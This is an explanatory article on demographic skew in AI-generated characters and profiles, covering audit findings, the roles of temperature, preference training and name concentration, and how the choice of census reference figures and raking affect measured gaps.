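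The share of White characters is above the official figure in these stories and below it in the occupational profiles. The models and reference statistics differ, and so does the task. The profiles came from a form with a field for ethnicity, which may prompt a model to vary it, while the stories only needed names. But asking for race or ethnicity does not always produce variety. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to imagine the person behind each one, including the person's race. GPT-4o made 99 percent of these people White, and the older GPT-3.5 made 89 percent White. The prompts also let the models choose each person's location, so no single country's census is the obvious comparison, but the results clearly lack variety even without one.

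In the same experiment, two models from one company differed widely on gender. GPT-3.5 made 91 percent of its people women, while GPT-4o made 26 percent women, 45 percent men and 29 percent non-binary. When Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a trait that psychologists associate with hostility and coldness, GPT-4o's non-binary share rose to 89 percent. A small group can therefore far exceed its real share because a model links it with undesirable traits.

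### More women, in much the same order

Early image generators mostly underrepresented women in high-status jobs compared with labour statistics. In Bloomberg's 2023 test of Stable Diffusion, women appeared in about 3 percent of pictures of judges, although they were 34 percent of American judges. Other audits that van der Linden and colleagues review found that image generators disproportionately depicted surgeons and physicians as White men.

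Text models have mostly leaned the other way. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model, and inferred gender from the main character's name. In a manual check of 3,000 stories, the inferred gender was correct nearly 99 percent of the time.

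Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of the main characters. Across the ten models, 35 occupations had at least 80 percent women, and only five had a similarly high share of men. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the labour statistics, depending on the model. People regard some of the jobs that became mostly female, such as lawyer, as neutral or slightly male. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper on gender in AI-written animal stories, describes a similar earlier finding by Spillner that women were overrepresented in some stereotypically male fields in ChatGPT's stories.

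Chen and colleagues also compared the stories with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. They ranked the occupations by share of men and compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often pairs of occupations appear in the same order in two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if agreement and disagreement are equally common. For all ten models, the ranking in the stories was closer to the human ratings (tau of 0.46 to 0.74) than to the labour statistics (0.34 to 0.66).

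The evidence for the "same stereotypes" in the study's title concerns only the order of the occupations. The gender shares in the stories were about five points further from people's ratings than from the labour statistics, because people thought of the jobs as more male than they are. For some models, the order in the stories was also only slightly closer to the ratings than to the statistics. For GPT-4o, the values of 0.57 and 0.54 mean that the stories agreed with the ratings on about 78 percent of pairs of occupations and with the statistics on about 77 percent.

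Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, had reached a similar conclusion by another method. They gave models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers and recorded which one the model chose. The choices matched people's beliefs about which jobs men and women do more closely than they matched labour statistics. Neither study shows where the models' association between gender and jobs came from.

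The evidence for a lean towards women is less clear in the 41-occupation audit because the result depends on the method. Averaged over all occupations, women came out modestly above their official share, but the pooled regression put them 6.1 points below it. The average counts every gap in full, including the 63 points by which Gemini exceeded the official share of women among engineers. The regression figure is an estimate for an occupation where 36 percent of workers are women. Van der Linden and colleagues also used a version of the regression that gives less weight to occupations with an unusually strong influence on the fitted curve.

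The reweighting matters a good deal for Gemini. The appendix also reports an ordinary regression without it. Converted into percentage points in the same way, that regression's estimate for women in Gemini's profiles is about one point above the official share, a gap too small to distinguish from zero, instead of 7.6 points below. The estimates for the other three models stay about 10 points above. The same profiles can therefore support a claim that women are overrepresented or that they are underrepresented, so a reader needs to know which summary produced it.

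### Other countries, languages and newer models

Not all audits outside the United States find an excess of women. For *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), researchers matched a set of occupations to the 2021 census of England and Wales and asked GPT-4 to write a biography for each, without asking for a gender. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 men and 102 women, plus a handful that belonged to neither group. Matching the census on broad types of work evidently did not make the set match it on sex.

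Language makes a difference too. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, most of whom work at the World Bank, tested eight models in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* (2026). The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three that developers had adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. For each of 22 roles, from engineer to caregiver for the elderly, the team asked each model directly who usually performs the role in a given country. Separately, they asked it to write something like a film or podcast featuring a person in that role.

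Official figures on these roles are scarce in Kenya and Nigeria, so the researchers used people's perceptions as their comparator instead of a census or labour survey. They recruited 695 people through Facebook and asked them who usually does each job or chore in their country. The answers had a correlation of 0.95 with labour statistics in the United States, where only 30 people took part. In India the correlation was 0.42, mainly because of differences in informal work, where official surveys miss many working women.

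When Kazemi and colleagues asked models directly how men and women share roles, the answers were close to those of the people surveyed. When the models wrote scripts, their characters were men more often than those answers implied. The average shift toward men was 0.72 points on a scale from −2 for men to +2 for women. For a role that a model had described as equally shared, this would mean about 68 men per 100 characters, if all of them had a clear gender. The shift was statistically significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant with English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria.

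An audit in English alone would have missed most of this. The result also fits the small trial by Zheng and colleagues, in which a DeepSeek model produced far fewer women in Chinese than in English. The excess of women in many audits may therefore come partly from prompting in English, but two studies with different tasks are not enough to settle that.

In English, newer models still tend to over-represent women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. The researchers requested 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations and compared the share of women in them with American labour statistics for 2025. Women exceeded their official share in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

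The raw version of OLMo 3, before post-training, already leaned toward women, and the odds that a character was a woman were about three times as high in the final version. In a job where the raw version wrote about women half the time, the final version would do so about three-quarters of the time. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly from a trial run, which could exaggerate the skew, but the raw version leaned the same way in nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered. In contrast, men were the main character in 82 percent of stories by GPT-2 XL, a much older model without post-training that Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

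Current models vary widely in how far they lean toward women. When Zheng and colleagues used prompts that did not mention gender, the results ranged from a modest majority of women for Qwen3.7-Max to almost no men for Claude Sonnet 5. An audit of one of these models therefore gives a buyer very little information about the shares to expect from another. It is also hard to tell whether models are improving from year to year, because audits from different years used different prompts.

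The ranking of occupations by their share of women is more stable than the overall share. Post-training raised the number of women in OLMo 3's stories across occupations, but over all its versions the odds that a character was a woman were still more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Concentration has also persisted, at least where researchers have measured it in recent models. The distributions Zheng and colleagues obtained from 2026 models were still much further from the official ones than chance could explain.

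## Why can the gap between groups be larger in the outputs than in reality?

In many occupations, a model's characters are more lopsided than the people who do the job. The model may have learned from text that was already lopsided, or it may have exaggerated a milder imbalance in that text. A simple equation separates the two possibilities:

output share − census share = (output share − training-text share) + (training-text share − census share)

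The training-text share cancels out, so the equation always holds. Suppose men are 60 percent of an occupation in the official figures, 70 percent of its members in the training text and 90 percent of the characters. Of the 30-point gap, 20 points arose in the model and 10 were already in the text. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If men are 75 percent of the occupation's members in the text but 60 percent of the characters, the outputs match the official figures, and an audit against the census would miss both errors.

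Researchers use "amplification" for both the whole gap and the first bracket alone. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) separates them, because the first bracket shows whether a model reflects its training data and the whole gap shows whether it reflects reality. For most commercial models, outsiders can measure only the whole gap, since the companies don't publish the training data. "The training text" is also a simplification, because a chatbot learns from several sources and a group's share can differ between them. It first learns to predict words from a vast collection of documents (pretraining), then learns from example conversations and from judgements of its answers (post-training).

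### How text differs from the population

Writers don't cover people in proportion to their numbers. Newspapers report on ministers and footballers far more than on cleaners, and much of the text that models learn from is decades old and describes the workforce of that time. Writers also tend to name a group mainly when it is unexpected, a habit called markedness, which skews the text further.

Seshadri and colleagues measured how often captions state a person's gender in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Among pictures of mechanics, 68 percent of the captions for women stated the person's gender, compared with 30 percent for men. Across the study's 62 occupations, captions tended to mention a woman's gender less often in jobs with more women (a correlation of −0.46).

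This habit has a large effect on prompts that don't specify a gender. Suppose one in ten of the mechanics in the pictures is a woman. At the rates above, women are 20 percent of the mechanics whose caption states a gender, and only 5 percent of those whose caption doesn't. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles a caption that doesn't state a gender, so a model that had learned the captions perfectly would respond with about 5 percent women, half their share in all the pictures.

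Something similar should happen in written text. A story about "a female mechanic" mainly affects how a model continues that phrase, and has less effect on how it continues the plain word "mechanic".

### Amplification that came mostly from the comparison

A careless comparison can make a model seem to amplify the imbalance in its training data when it reproduces the data quite closely. Seshadri and colleagues first made the usual comparison. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of" a given worker, and compared them with 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. They defined amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures. If women are 25 percent of engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent in the generated ones, the amplification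 is 15 percentage points.

The amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts. Most of it disappeared when the researchers made the captions and the prompts more alike.

| Basis of the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| The captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
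| The most similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The similarity between training captions and prompts matters because the same word can refer to different people in a caption and in a short prompt. The people called "president" in training captions included the presidents of a charity, a business association and a cricket board, whereas the short prompt produced heads of state.

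The bottom row slightly understates the model's amplification. More than half of the captions state a gender, and a generator that follows such a caption will almost automatically match the gender in the training picture. For captions that left gender out, the amplification was 2.05 points. All these averages also exclude occupations in which the majority switched from men to women, or the reverse, between the training pictures and the outputs, so they measure only exaggeration.

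Comparing like with like matters for language models too, but the Stable Diffusion numbers don't apply to them. Researchers can use captions to find the training pictures that match a prompt, but it is much less clear which passages in billions of documents correspond to "Generate a profile for a nurse". This version of Stable Diffusion also wasn't trained on human judgements, as chatbots are, so the study can't show what that training does. *How far can bias go?* (2024) provides the nearest evidence for text. It compared the shares of women and men in a public collection of training text with those in the outputs of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same series as OLMo 3. Before post-training, the model's shares closely followed those in the text across occupations, although women's share was lower in the outputs throughout.

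None of this reduces the gap between outputs and population. Choosing better captions only moves percentage points from one bracket of the equation to the other. A different prompt, however, can change the total gap. In Seshadri and colleagues' generated images, women were 9 percent of attorneys with the prompt "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65 percent with "A photo of an attorney at work".

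### Why the best guess is always the majority

Pretraining does not reward a model for exaggerating. It penalises the model more when the model gave a lower probability to the word that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text. If "he" comes next in 60 percent of cases and "she" in 40, a model that gives "he" a probability of 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.97 bits. A model that gives "he" 99 percent has an average penalty of 2.67 bits, because it gives "she" at most 1 percent and is penalised heavily whenever "she" appears.

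When the task is to give the single best answer, the incentive is to always choose the most likely option. If someone guesses the sex of unseen workers in an occupation that is 60 percent male, always guessing "man" will be right 60 percent of the time, while guessing "man" 60 percent of the time and "woman" 40 percent will be right only 52 percent of the time. But a hundred best guesses produce an imaginary workforce that is 100 percent male, even though each guess was reasonable. Any shift in this direction, where likely options become likelier at the expense of the rest, is called sharpening.

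Setting the temperature below 1 increases the differences between a model's output probabilities. Each probability is raised to the power of one divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69 and 31 percent. At 0.2 the power is 5, and the split is 88 to 12. The gap between the groups therefore grows from 20 points to 38 at the first setting and 77 at the second.

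Real models apply the temperature to each token (a word or part of a word), not directly to a person's sex. The calculation is a fair approximation when one token determines the person's sex, as "he" or "she" often does.

However, sharpening can't turn a minority into a majority if the model is choosing directly between the groups, because the larger probability is still larger after both are squared. Where van der Linden and colleagues found a reversed majority, as with the mostly female chefs, either the training text had a different majority from the workforce or something other than sharpening caused the reversal.

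Temperature also can't explain most of the concentration in audits that use the default setting. Several providers, including OpenAI and Google, set the default to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The sharpening in these models must have happened during training.

### What training on preferences does to the odds

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard way of training a chatbot on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model learns to assign rewards to responses, so that the difference between two rewards corresponds to how often people prefer one to the other. A difference of 0 corresponds to 50/50, and a difference of 1 to about 73/27. The chatbot then trains to maximise

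average reward − β × (distance from its earlier probabilities)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for changing too much. The best solution has a simple form. For any two responses,

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose 60 percent of the characters a model writes in some occupation are men (odds of 1.5 to 1), and stories about men earn a slightly higher reward. If the reward difference divided by β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72 to 4.08 to 1, or 80 percent men.

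If β is small, even a tiny reward difference can widen the gap substantially. When 51 percent of annotators prefer one response and 49 percent the other, the reward difference is only 0.04. With a β of 0.04, the exponent is 1, and the share rises from 60 to 80 percent. With no penalty, the model would give the 51 percent response every time, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They also show that the penalty carries over any imbalance in the earlier model, even when the rewards represent people's preferences perfectly. With a β of 1, the 51/49 preference would move the original 60 percent only to about 61, above both the annotators' 51 percent and an even split.

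Replacing the usual penalty with a term that favours spreading probability over more responses reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent in one small model and 41 percent in another. These tests did not measure demographic shares, but they support the view that the usual penalty causes part of the distortion.

The next table compares the two formulas for a group that starts with 80, 60 or 40 percent. The last column shows the result if the reward favours this group.

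| Starting share | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Preference training, exponent of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| 40% | 31% | 12% | 64% |

A low temperature makes large shares larger and small shares smaller. A constant reward for one group raises its share everywhere and can turn a minority into a majority. When auditors plot many occupations at once, the slope they estimate roughly corresponds to the effect of temperature, and the shift to the effect of the reward. If they find a large shift toward women, a low temperature alone would not have produced it.

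Preference training can also sharpen the distribution, as a low temperature does, if annotators prefer typical responses. The reward then rises with the logarithm of the probability the model already gave a response, and the formula raises every old probability to a power greater than 1. If this reward and the penalty have equal weight, the power is 2, and 60 percent becomes 69 percent, just as at a temperature of 0.5. But this sharpening is permanently part of the model, so it affects outputs even when the user leaves the temperature at 1.

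### Do annotators prefer the typical, and does variety fall?

There is evidence that annotators have this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that people tended to favour responses to which a model without post-training assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that learned these judgements perfectly would pass the preference on to the language model trained with it.

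Developers often use another language model as the judge instead of a person, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that model judges favour text they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it, and that in creative writing they prefer a typical AI style to the less predictable style of humans.

Several studies have also measured a loss of variety after post-training, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises two of them. Kirk and colleagues found less variety after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after fine-tuning on examples alone. Liu traced the loss to the preference stage. After that stage, between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each received answers that all meant the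 same thing. Users may want that consistency for factual questions, but it becomes a problem when it carries over to requests for an invented person, which have no single correct answer.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes these training methods as concentrating probability on a narrow set of preferred responses. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) had already warned social scientists that gpt-3.5-turbo might be less accurate than the older GPT-2 and GPT-3 when told to write as a member of a certain demographic group.

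Variety doesn't always fall, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model's outputs less or more varied than the text they should imitate, depending on the model and the data.

The evidence about demographics is also indirect. Variety in wording or meaning is different from variety in who appears, and annotators seldom compare two stories that differ only in the main character's sex or ethnicity. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for annotators' biases, reports that no known public preference dataset both identifies its annotators and includes responses with gender- or race-coded markers. Its experiment on such markers uses simulated annotators with planted biases. It is therefore still unclear whether real annotators reward stories in which a nurse or engineer has the expected sex or ethnicity.

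### How sharpening can enlarge a minority

Sharpening favours whatever option is likeliest, and the options may be names instead of groups. This can increase a minority's share.

In an invented population, 80 percent of people belong to a majority and 20 percent to a minority. The majority shares 100 equally common names, so each belongs to 0.8 percent of the whole population. In the minority, one name belongs to 5 percent of the whole population, and 20 other names belong to 0.75 percent each. A model that has learned these frequencies picks a name, and the name determines the character's group.

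| | Population | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 100 names | 80% | 64% | 1% |
| Minority, most common name | 5% | 25% | 98.8% |
| Minority, 20 other names | 15% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Minority in total | 20% | 36% | 99% |

The minority's share rises to 36 percent and then to 99 percent because its most popular name is more than six times as common as any majority name. Its other 20 names become less common, so nearly all the minority characters in these stories would have the same name.

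If the same model chose the group first and the name afterwards, the minority's share would instead fall from 20 percent to 6 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.1 percent at 0.2. The order in which a model chooses a character's details can therefore determine whether a group is over- or underrepresented, even if what the model has learned about the population stays the same.

This may matter for real audits. The form that van der Linden and colleagues used lists the name before the gender and the ethnicity. If the models filled it in from top to bottom, a default name could have determined the ethnicity. That might explain why nearly every worker in a few occupations came out Asian, though the team did not test this. Their profiles are public, so other researchers could test it.

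The population in this example is only an illustration. Real names consist of several tokens, and the job and setting also affect the choice. Some real groups do resemble the minority in the table. For example, a large proportion of Vietnamese people share the surname Nguyen.

### Marcus Chen, Elena Vasquez and Elias

Language models can give the same name repeatedly. In the blog post *AI Names*, Voss describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 one hundred times to name a software developer in a novel. It answered "Marcus Chen" every time. An auditor who inferred ethnicity from surnames would conclude that all of this model's software developers were Asian. The model gave plumbers 46 different names in 100 runs, including Mario Castellano and Frank Kowalski, but all 46 were men's names.

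Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for biographies of fictional experts at a temperature of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the expert Aris Thorne in 93 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of 30 biographies. A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so they must already have been this concentrated.

About two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's experts would count as Hispanic by surname, compared with roughly one in five American residents. One name accounts for most of that share, and it appeared in 6 to 30 percent of the biographies from the other eight Claude versions tested. These percentages are rough because each version received only 30 prompts, but a fall this large would noticeably change the result of an audit based on names. An auditor might report that Hispanic representation had dropped sharply between versions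 when the main change was that one name appeared less often.

Ordinary prompts also produce this concentration. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random share a first name. With ordinary prompts, it averaged 7.3 percent, about the same as if every character's name were drawn from only 14 equally common names. In the invented population above, the chance is 1 percent before sharpening and 6.7 percent at a temperature of 0.5, so the level of concentration in the table's milder case is realistic.

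When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models a list of overused names to avoid, the models began repeating other names instead. We would expect this if the models make the likeliest of the remaining options even more likely.

However, the illustration doesn't fit in one respect, because it assumes that the winning name is the most common one in the population. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories with prompts as plain as "Write a story", and Elias appeared in 26.5 percent of them. They then counted the name in several collections of text, including the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data is public.

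| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Novels published 2007–2021 | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining text | 4.0 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |

The name is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in published novels, and 46 times as frequent as in the post-training stories. A low temperature can't produce this excess from the overall frequencies, because it would favor names that are more common.

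Hamilton and Mimno identified 11 words that recur in the generated stories, including Elias, Mara, Elara and "lighthouse". At least one appears in 88.3 percent of the generated stories but in fewer than 4 percent of those in OLMo 3's post-training data. The proportion was 3 percent in the example conversations, 8 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the final reinforcement-learning stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards the small set of safe stories that remain. If they are right, a character's apparent ethnicity could depend on which names happened to appear in a few thousand inoffensive stories and have very little to do with census proportions.

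### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Gadhia and colleagues collected stories from four successive versions of OLMo 3, which shows more directly where a demographic skew arises. The base version had only been pretrained. The second was also trained on example conversations, the third then on pairs of better and worse responses, and the fourth then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

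The researchers estimated how the odds that a character was a woman changed relative to the base version. The last column below shows what that change would mean for an occupation where the base version wrote about women half the time.

| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | Women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example conversations | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
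| After preference pairs | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the rise had occurred by the end of the first stage. The estimates keep increasing after that, but the intervals overlap so much that the later increases could be due to chance. Preference training, the likely cause under the theory above, was therefore not the main source of the extra women in this model's outputs.

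Part of the first jump could come from a difference in prompts. A base model can only continue a text, so its prompt was a first-person introduction that ended with the opening words of the story, while the later versions were given an instruction. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between the later versions, which all had the same prompt. Every prompt also included an invitation to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, so the results describe the demographic mix that the models produce on request more than the mix they produce spontaneously.

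Gadhia and colleagues then searched the roughly 2.1 million example conversations for an explanation. Words such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" were 7.7 percent more frequent than their male counterparts. If the odds of a female character had followed this ratio, they would have been multiplied by about 1.08 instead of 2.31. In terms of the equation at the start of the section, the output shifted toward women even though most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men in the fine-tuning data.

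But the search doesn't rule out the example conversations as the cause. For the occupations, the researchers classified the text that users had written, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the responses. The count of gendered words covered the whole collection, most of which is unrelated to stories about workers. Hamilton and Mimno's results suggest that a small number of stories can disproportionately influence what a model writes. A closer test would count women and men in the responses that tell stories about people at work.

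OLMo 3's stories became more varied in wording and content after each stage, even as the share of women rose, so loss of variety doesn't explain the result either. The change looks more like the shift in the earlier table, where a constant bonus raises one group's odds everywhere, than like sharpening. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that deliberate adjustments for diversity caused similar reversals in Gemini, but the OLMo 3 study doesn't identify such an adjustment.

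Sharpening does appear in the effect of temperature. Gadhia and colleagues ran every version at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and estimated that going from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of a female character by about two and a half. This increase is expected for a model whose default character is usually a woman. For carpenters and mechanics, where the default is a man, the same formula predicts fewer women at low temperatures, but we can't tell whether that happened because the published estimate is an average across all 15 occupations.

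## Which population figures should be the reference?

An auditor measures skew as the gap between a group's share of the model's characters and its share in an official table. The auditor can therefore make the same characters look more or less skewed by picking a different table, and often several tables are reasonable choices.

More than a third of the papers reviewed in *Missing the Margins* don't specify a target population. Twenty-nine percent of the studies reached a positive conclusion about the models, but of these, 35 percent didn't specify which gender groups they examined and 47 percent didn't specify which racial groups. Without those details, readers can't check the conclusions against an official table because they don't know which rows to compare.

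### City, region or country

Mucher and colleagues compared their portraits of "a person from Baltimore" with the population inside the city limits, which is about 60 percent Black. But only about a fifth of the metropolitan area's 2.8 million people live inside those limits, and the area as a whole is about 30 percent Black. Someone from the suburb of Towson might well say they come from Baltimore. If 45 percent of a model's portraits depicted Black people, that share would be about 15 points below the city's figure and 15 points above the metropolitan one. A school district studying its own pupils would need figures for pupils, who differ from residents overall in age and often in ethnicity.

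National figures can hide large local errors. Suppose a country consists of two equally large cities, and a demographic group makes up 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other, so it makes up half of the country. If half of a model's characters belong to that group whichever city the prompt names, the model matches the national figure exactly but is 30 points too low for the first city and 30 points too high for the second. The national Black share of about one in seven would be some 46 points too low for Baltimore.

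Local audits have the opposite weakness. A model's outputs could match the census figures for every large city in a study and still differ from the national figures, because many people live in small towns and rural areas.

When a prompt names no place, any reference is partly a guess. "A nurse" in an English prompt could work in Manchester or Manila. American labour statistics are convenient for that prompt, but the auditor should say that using them is an assumption.

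### Residents, adults, citizens or workers

The next choice is which residents to count. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, women were 51.2 percent of Americans aged 16 and over in 2025, but 47.1 percent of those with jobs. These figures exclude soldiers and people in prisons or nursing homes.

Age limits also change the reference figures for ethnicity. In the 2020 US census, 18.7 percent of all residents were Hispanic, compared with 16.8 percent of adults. If a model's characters are nearly all adults, the adult figure is the fairer comparison.

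Counting foreign residents changes the reference figures much more in some countries than in others. They made up about 4 percent of South Korea's adult residents in 2024. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they are the great majority, so a model that depicted only citizens there would be close to the citizens-only table and very far from the table of all residents.

For occupations, the auditor also has to match a word in the prompt to an official job category. In the 2025 tables, women are 8 percent of truck drivers, 14 percent of taxi drivers and 37 percent of transit and intercity bus drivers, and "a driver" could be any of these. Official categories also change, so Van der Linden and colleagues had to replace several retired categories from an earlier audit with their nearest equivalents. They acknowledge that models may interpret some job titles differently from the statisticians,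 but point out that their largest gaps are in jobs with unambiguous titles, such as housekeeper. This is a good defence of the extreme results but doesn't help much with the moderate ones.

The choice of occupational category can greatly change the measured gap. About 3 percent of Bloomberg's pictures of judges showed women, and Bloomberg compared this with a figure of 34 percent for American judges. The 2019 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* puts women at 52.5 percent of "judges, magistrates, and other judicial workers". Using that figure raises the shortfall from 31 percentage points to nearly 50. The official category is broader than most people's idea of a judge. It also covers only 70,000 workers, so the estimate probably comes from a few dozen survey respondents in any month.

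### The year

The American workforce has changed enough in a few years to affect an audit. The table combines the 2019 figures with figures for 2023, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*, and for October 2026, the bureau's newest.

| Share of employed people | 2019 | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.7% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
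| Black | 12.3% | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Hispanic | 17.6% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

If 45 percent of the workers in a model's outputs were White, the same model would be 33 points below the 2019 figure and 28 points below the latest one. Not all of the change between those figures reflects hiring. The last column is a single month, while the others are yearly averages, and every January statisticians update the population estimates they use to scale the survey. The 2025 averages cover only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the survey from taking place that October.

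The right year depends on what the auditor wants to know. Current figures show whether the characters resemble today's workforce. Older figures, from the period when the training text was written, may be a fairer test of whether the model distorted what it learned. A story about a nurse in 1950 should be compared with figures from that year.

### One million Korean personas

Song and Hong measured how much the date and the definition of the population matter by comparing one fixed set of profiles, NVIDIA's million Korean personas, with many official distributions. A language model wrote the personas' descriptions, but a separate statistical model, which drew on official population data, had already set their sex, age and province. This is why the personas come much closer to official figures than characters whose attributes a language model chooses freely.

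The next table gives the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the personas and each official distribution across 204 groups formed by sex, broad age band and province.

| Official distribution | Distance from the personas (points) |
|---|---|
| Register, October 2024 | 0.83 |
| Census, Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.56 |
| Census, all residents, November 2024 | 1.42 |
| Register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
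| Register, October 2025 | 1.25 |
| Census, Korean nationals, November 2025 | 1.39 |
| Census, all residents, November 2025 | 1.49 |
| Register, April 2026 | 1.81 |

Across the 19 monthly editions of the register tested, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points. It was 1.81 points for the April 2026 register and 0.56 for the 2024 census of nationals, the two most recent official sources when NVIDIA released the personas. A distance of 1.81 points is similar to the margin of error of a poll of about 2,900 people, and 0.56 to that of a poll of about 30,000.

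Much of the difference came from ageing. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2 percent of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.3 percent in April 2026, but they stayed at 15.2 percent of the personas, which don't get older. An auditor who used only the April 2026 register would have found a shortage of old people, concentrated in Seoul and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi, and might have blamed the software. That pattern disappears when the personas are compared with the January 2025 register.

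The official distributions changed over time by almost as much as the personas appeared to be off. The April 2026 register differed by 1.60 points from the edition of 15 months earlier and by 1.81 points from the personas. The census distribution of Korean nationals changed by 1.27 points between 2024 and 2025. Each of these changes was more than twice the smallest distance between the personas and the same official source.

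Changing the definition had an effect of similar size. In the autumn of 2024, including foreign residents raised the distance from 0.56 to 1.42. A year later, the ranking of the sources had also changed, and the register was closer to the personas than either version of the census.

The distance from the April 2026 register also depends on the number of age categories, rising from 1.81 points to 2.65 with five-year bands and to 4.21 with single years of age. Finer groups reveal errors that cancel out within broad ones, but they also increase random variation.

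Song and Hong don't conclude that NVIDIA used the 2024 census of nationals, despite the close match, because they compared only a few candidate sets of figures and NVIDIA's documentation doesn't identify the tables it used, their dates or the population they cover. They ask publishers of such datasets to disclose all three, and users to repeat the check with current figures.

A polling company would want to know about a difference of one or two points, but it would hardly affect an audit that finds a 30-point gap. The date of the reference figures and their treatment of foreigners matter most when the outputs are already close to the population, at least in a country like South Korea.

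### What raking can repair

If a set of profiles has drifted from the population, the user can give some profiles more weight than others. One common method is raking, which adjusts the weights until the total for each attribute matches the official one. Korean pollsters use it to correct their samples. It works on one attribute at a time, as in this invented example:

| | Population | Profiles | After matching sex | After matching age |
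|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 25% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Young women | 15% | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| Older men | 25% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Older women | 35% | 16% | 20% | 30% |

Men are 60 percent of the profiles but half of the population, so the first step multiplies every man's weight by 50/60 and every woman's by 50/40. Young people are still 60 percent of the weighted total but only 40 percent of the population, so the second step multiplies their weights by 40/60 and those of older people by 60/40. Two steps are enough here, but in real data, correcting for age usually shifts the totals for men and women slightly, so the software repeats the steps until every total matches.

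The weighted profiles have the right proportions of men, women, young people and older people, but young women are still five points too common and older women five points too rare. Raking uses only the population totals for each sex and each age group, not for each combination of the two. In the example, it reduces the total variation distance from 20 points to 10.

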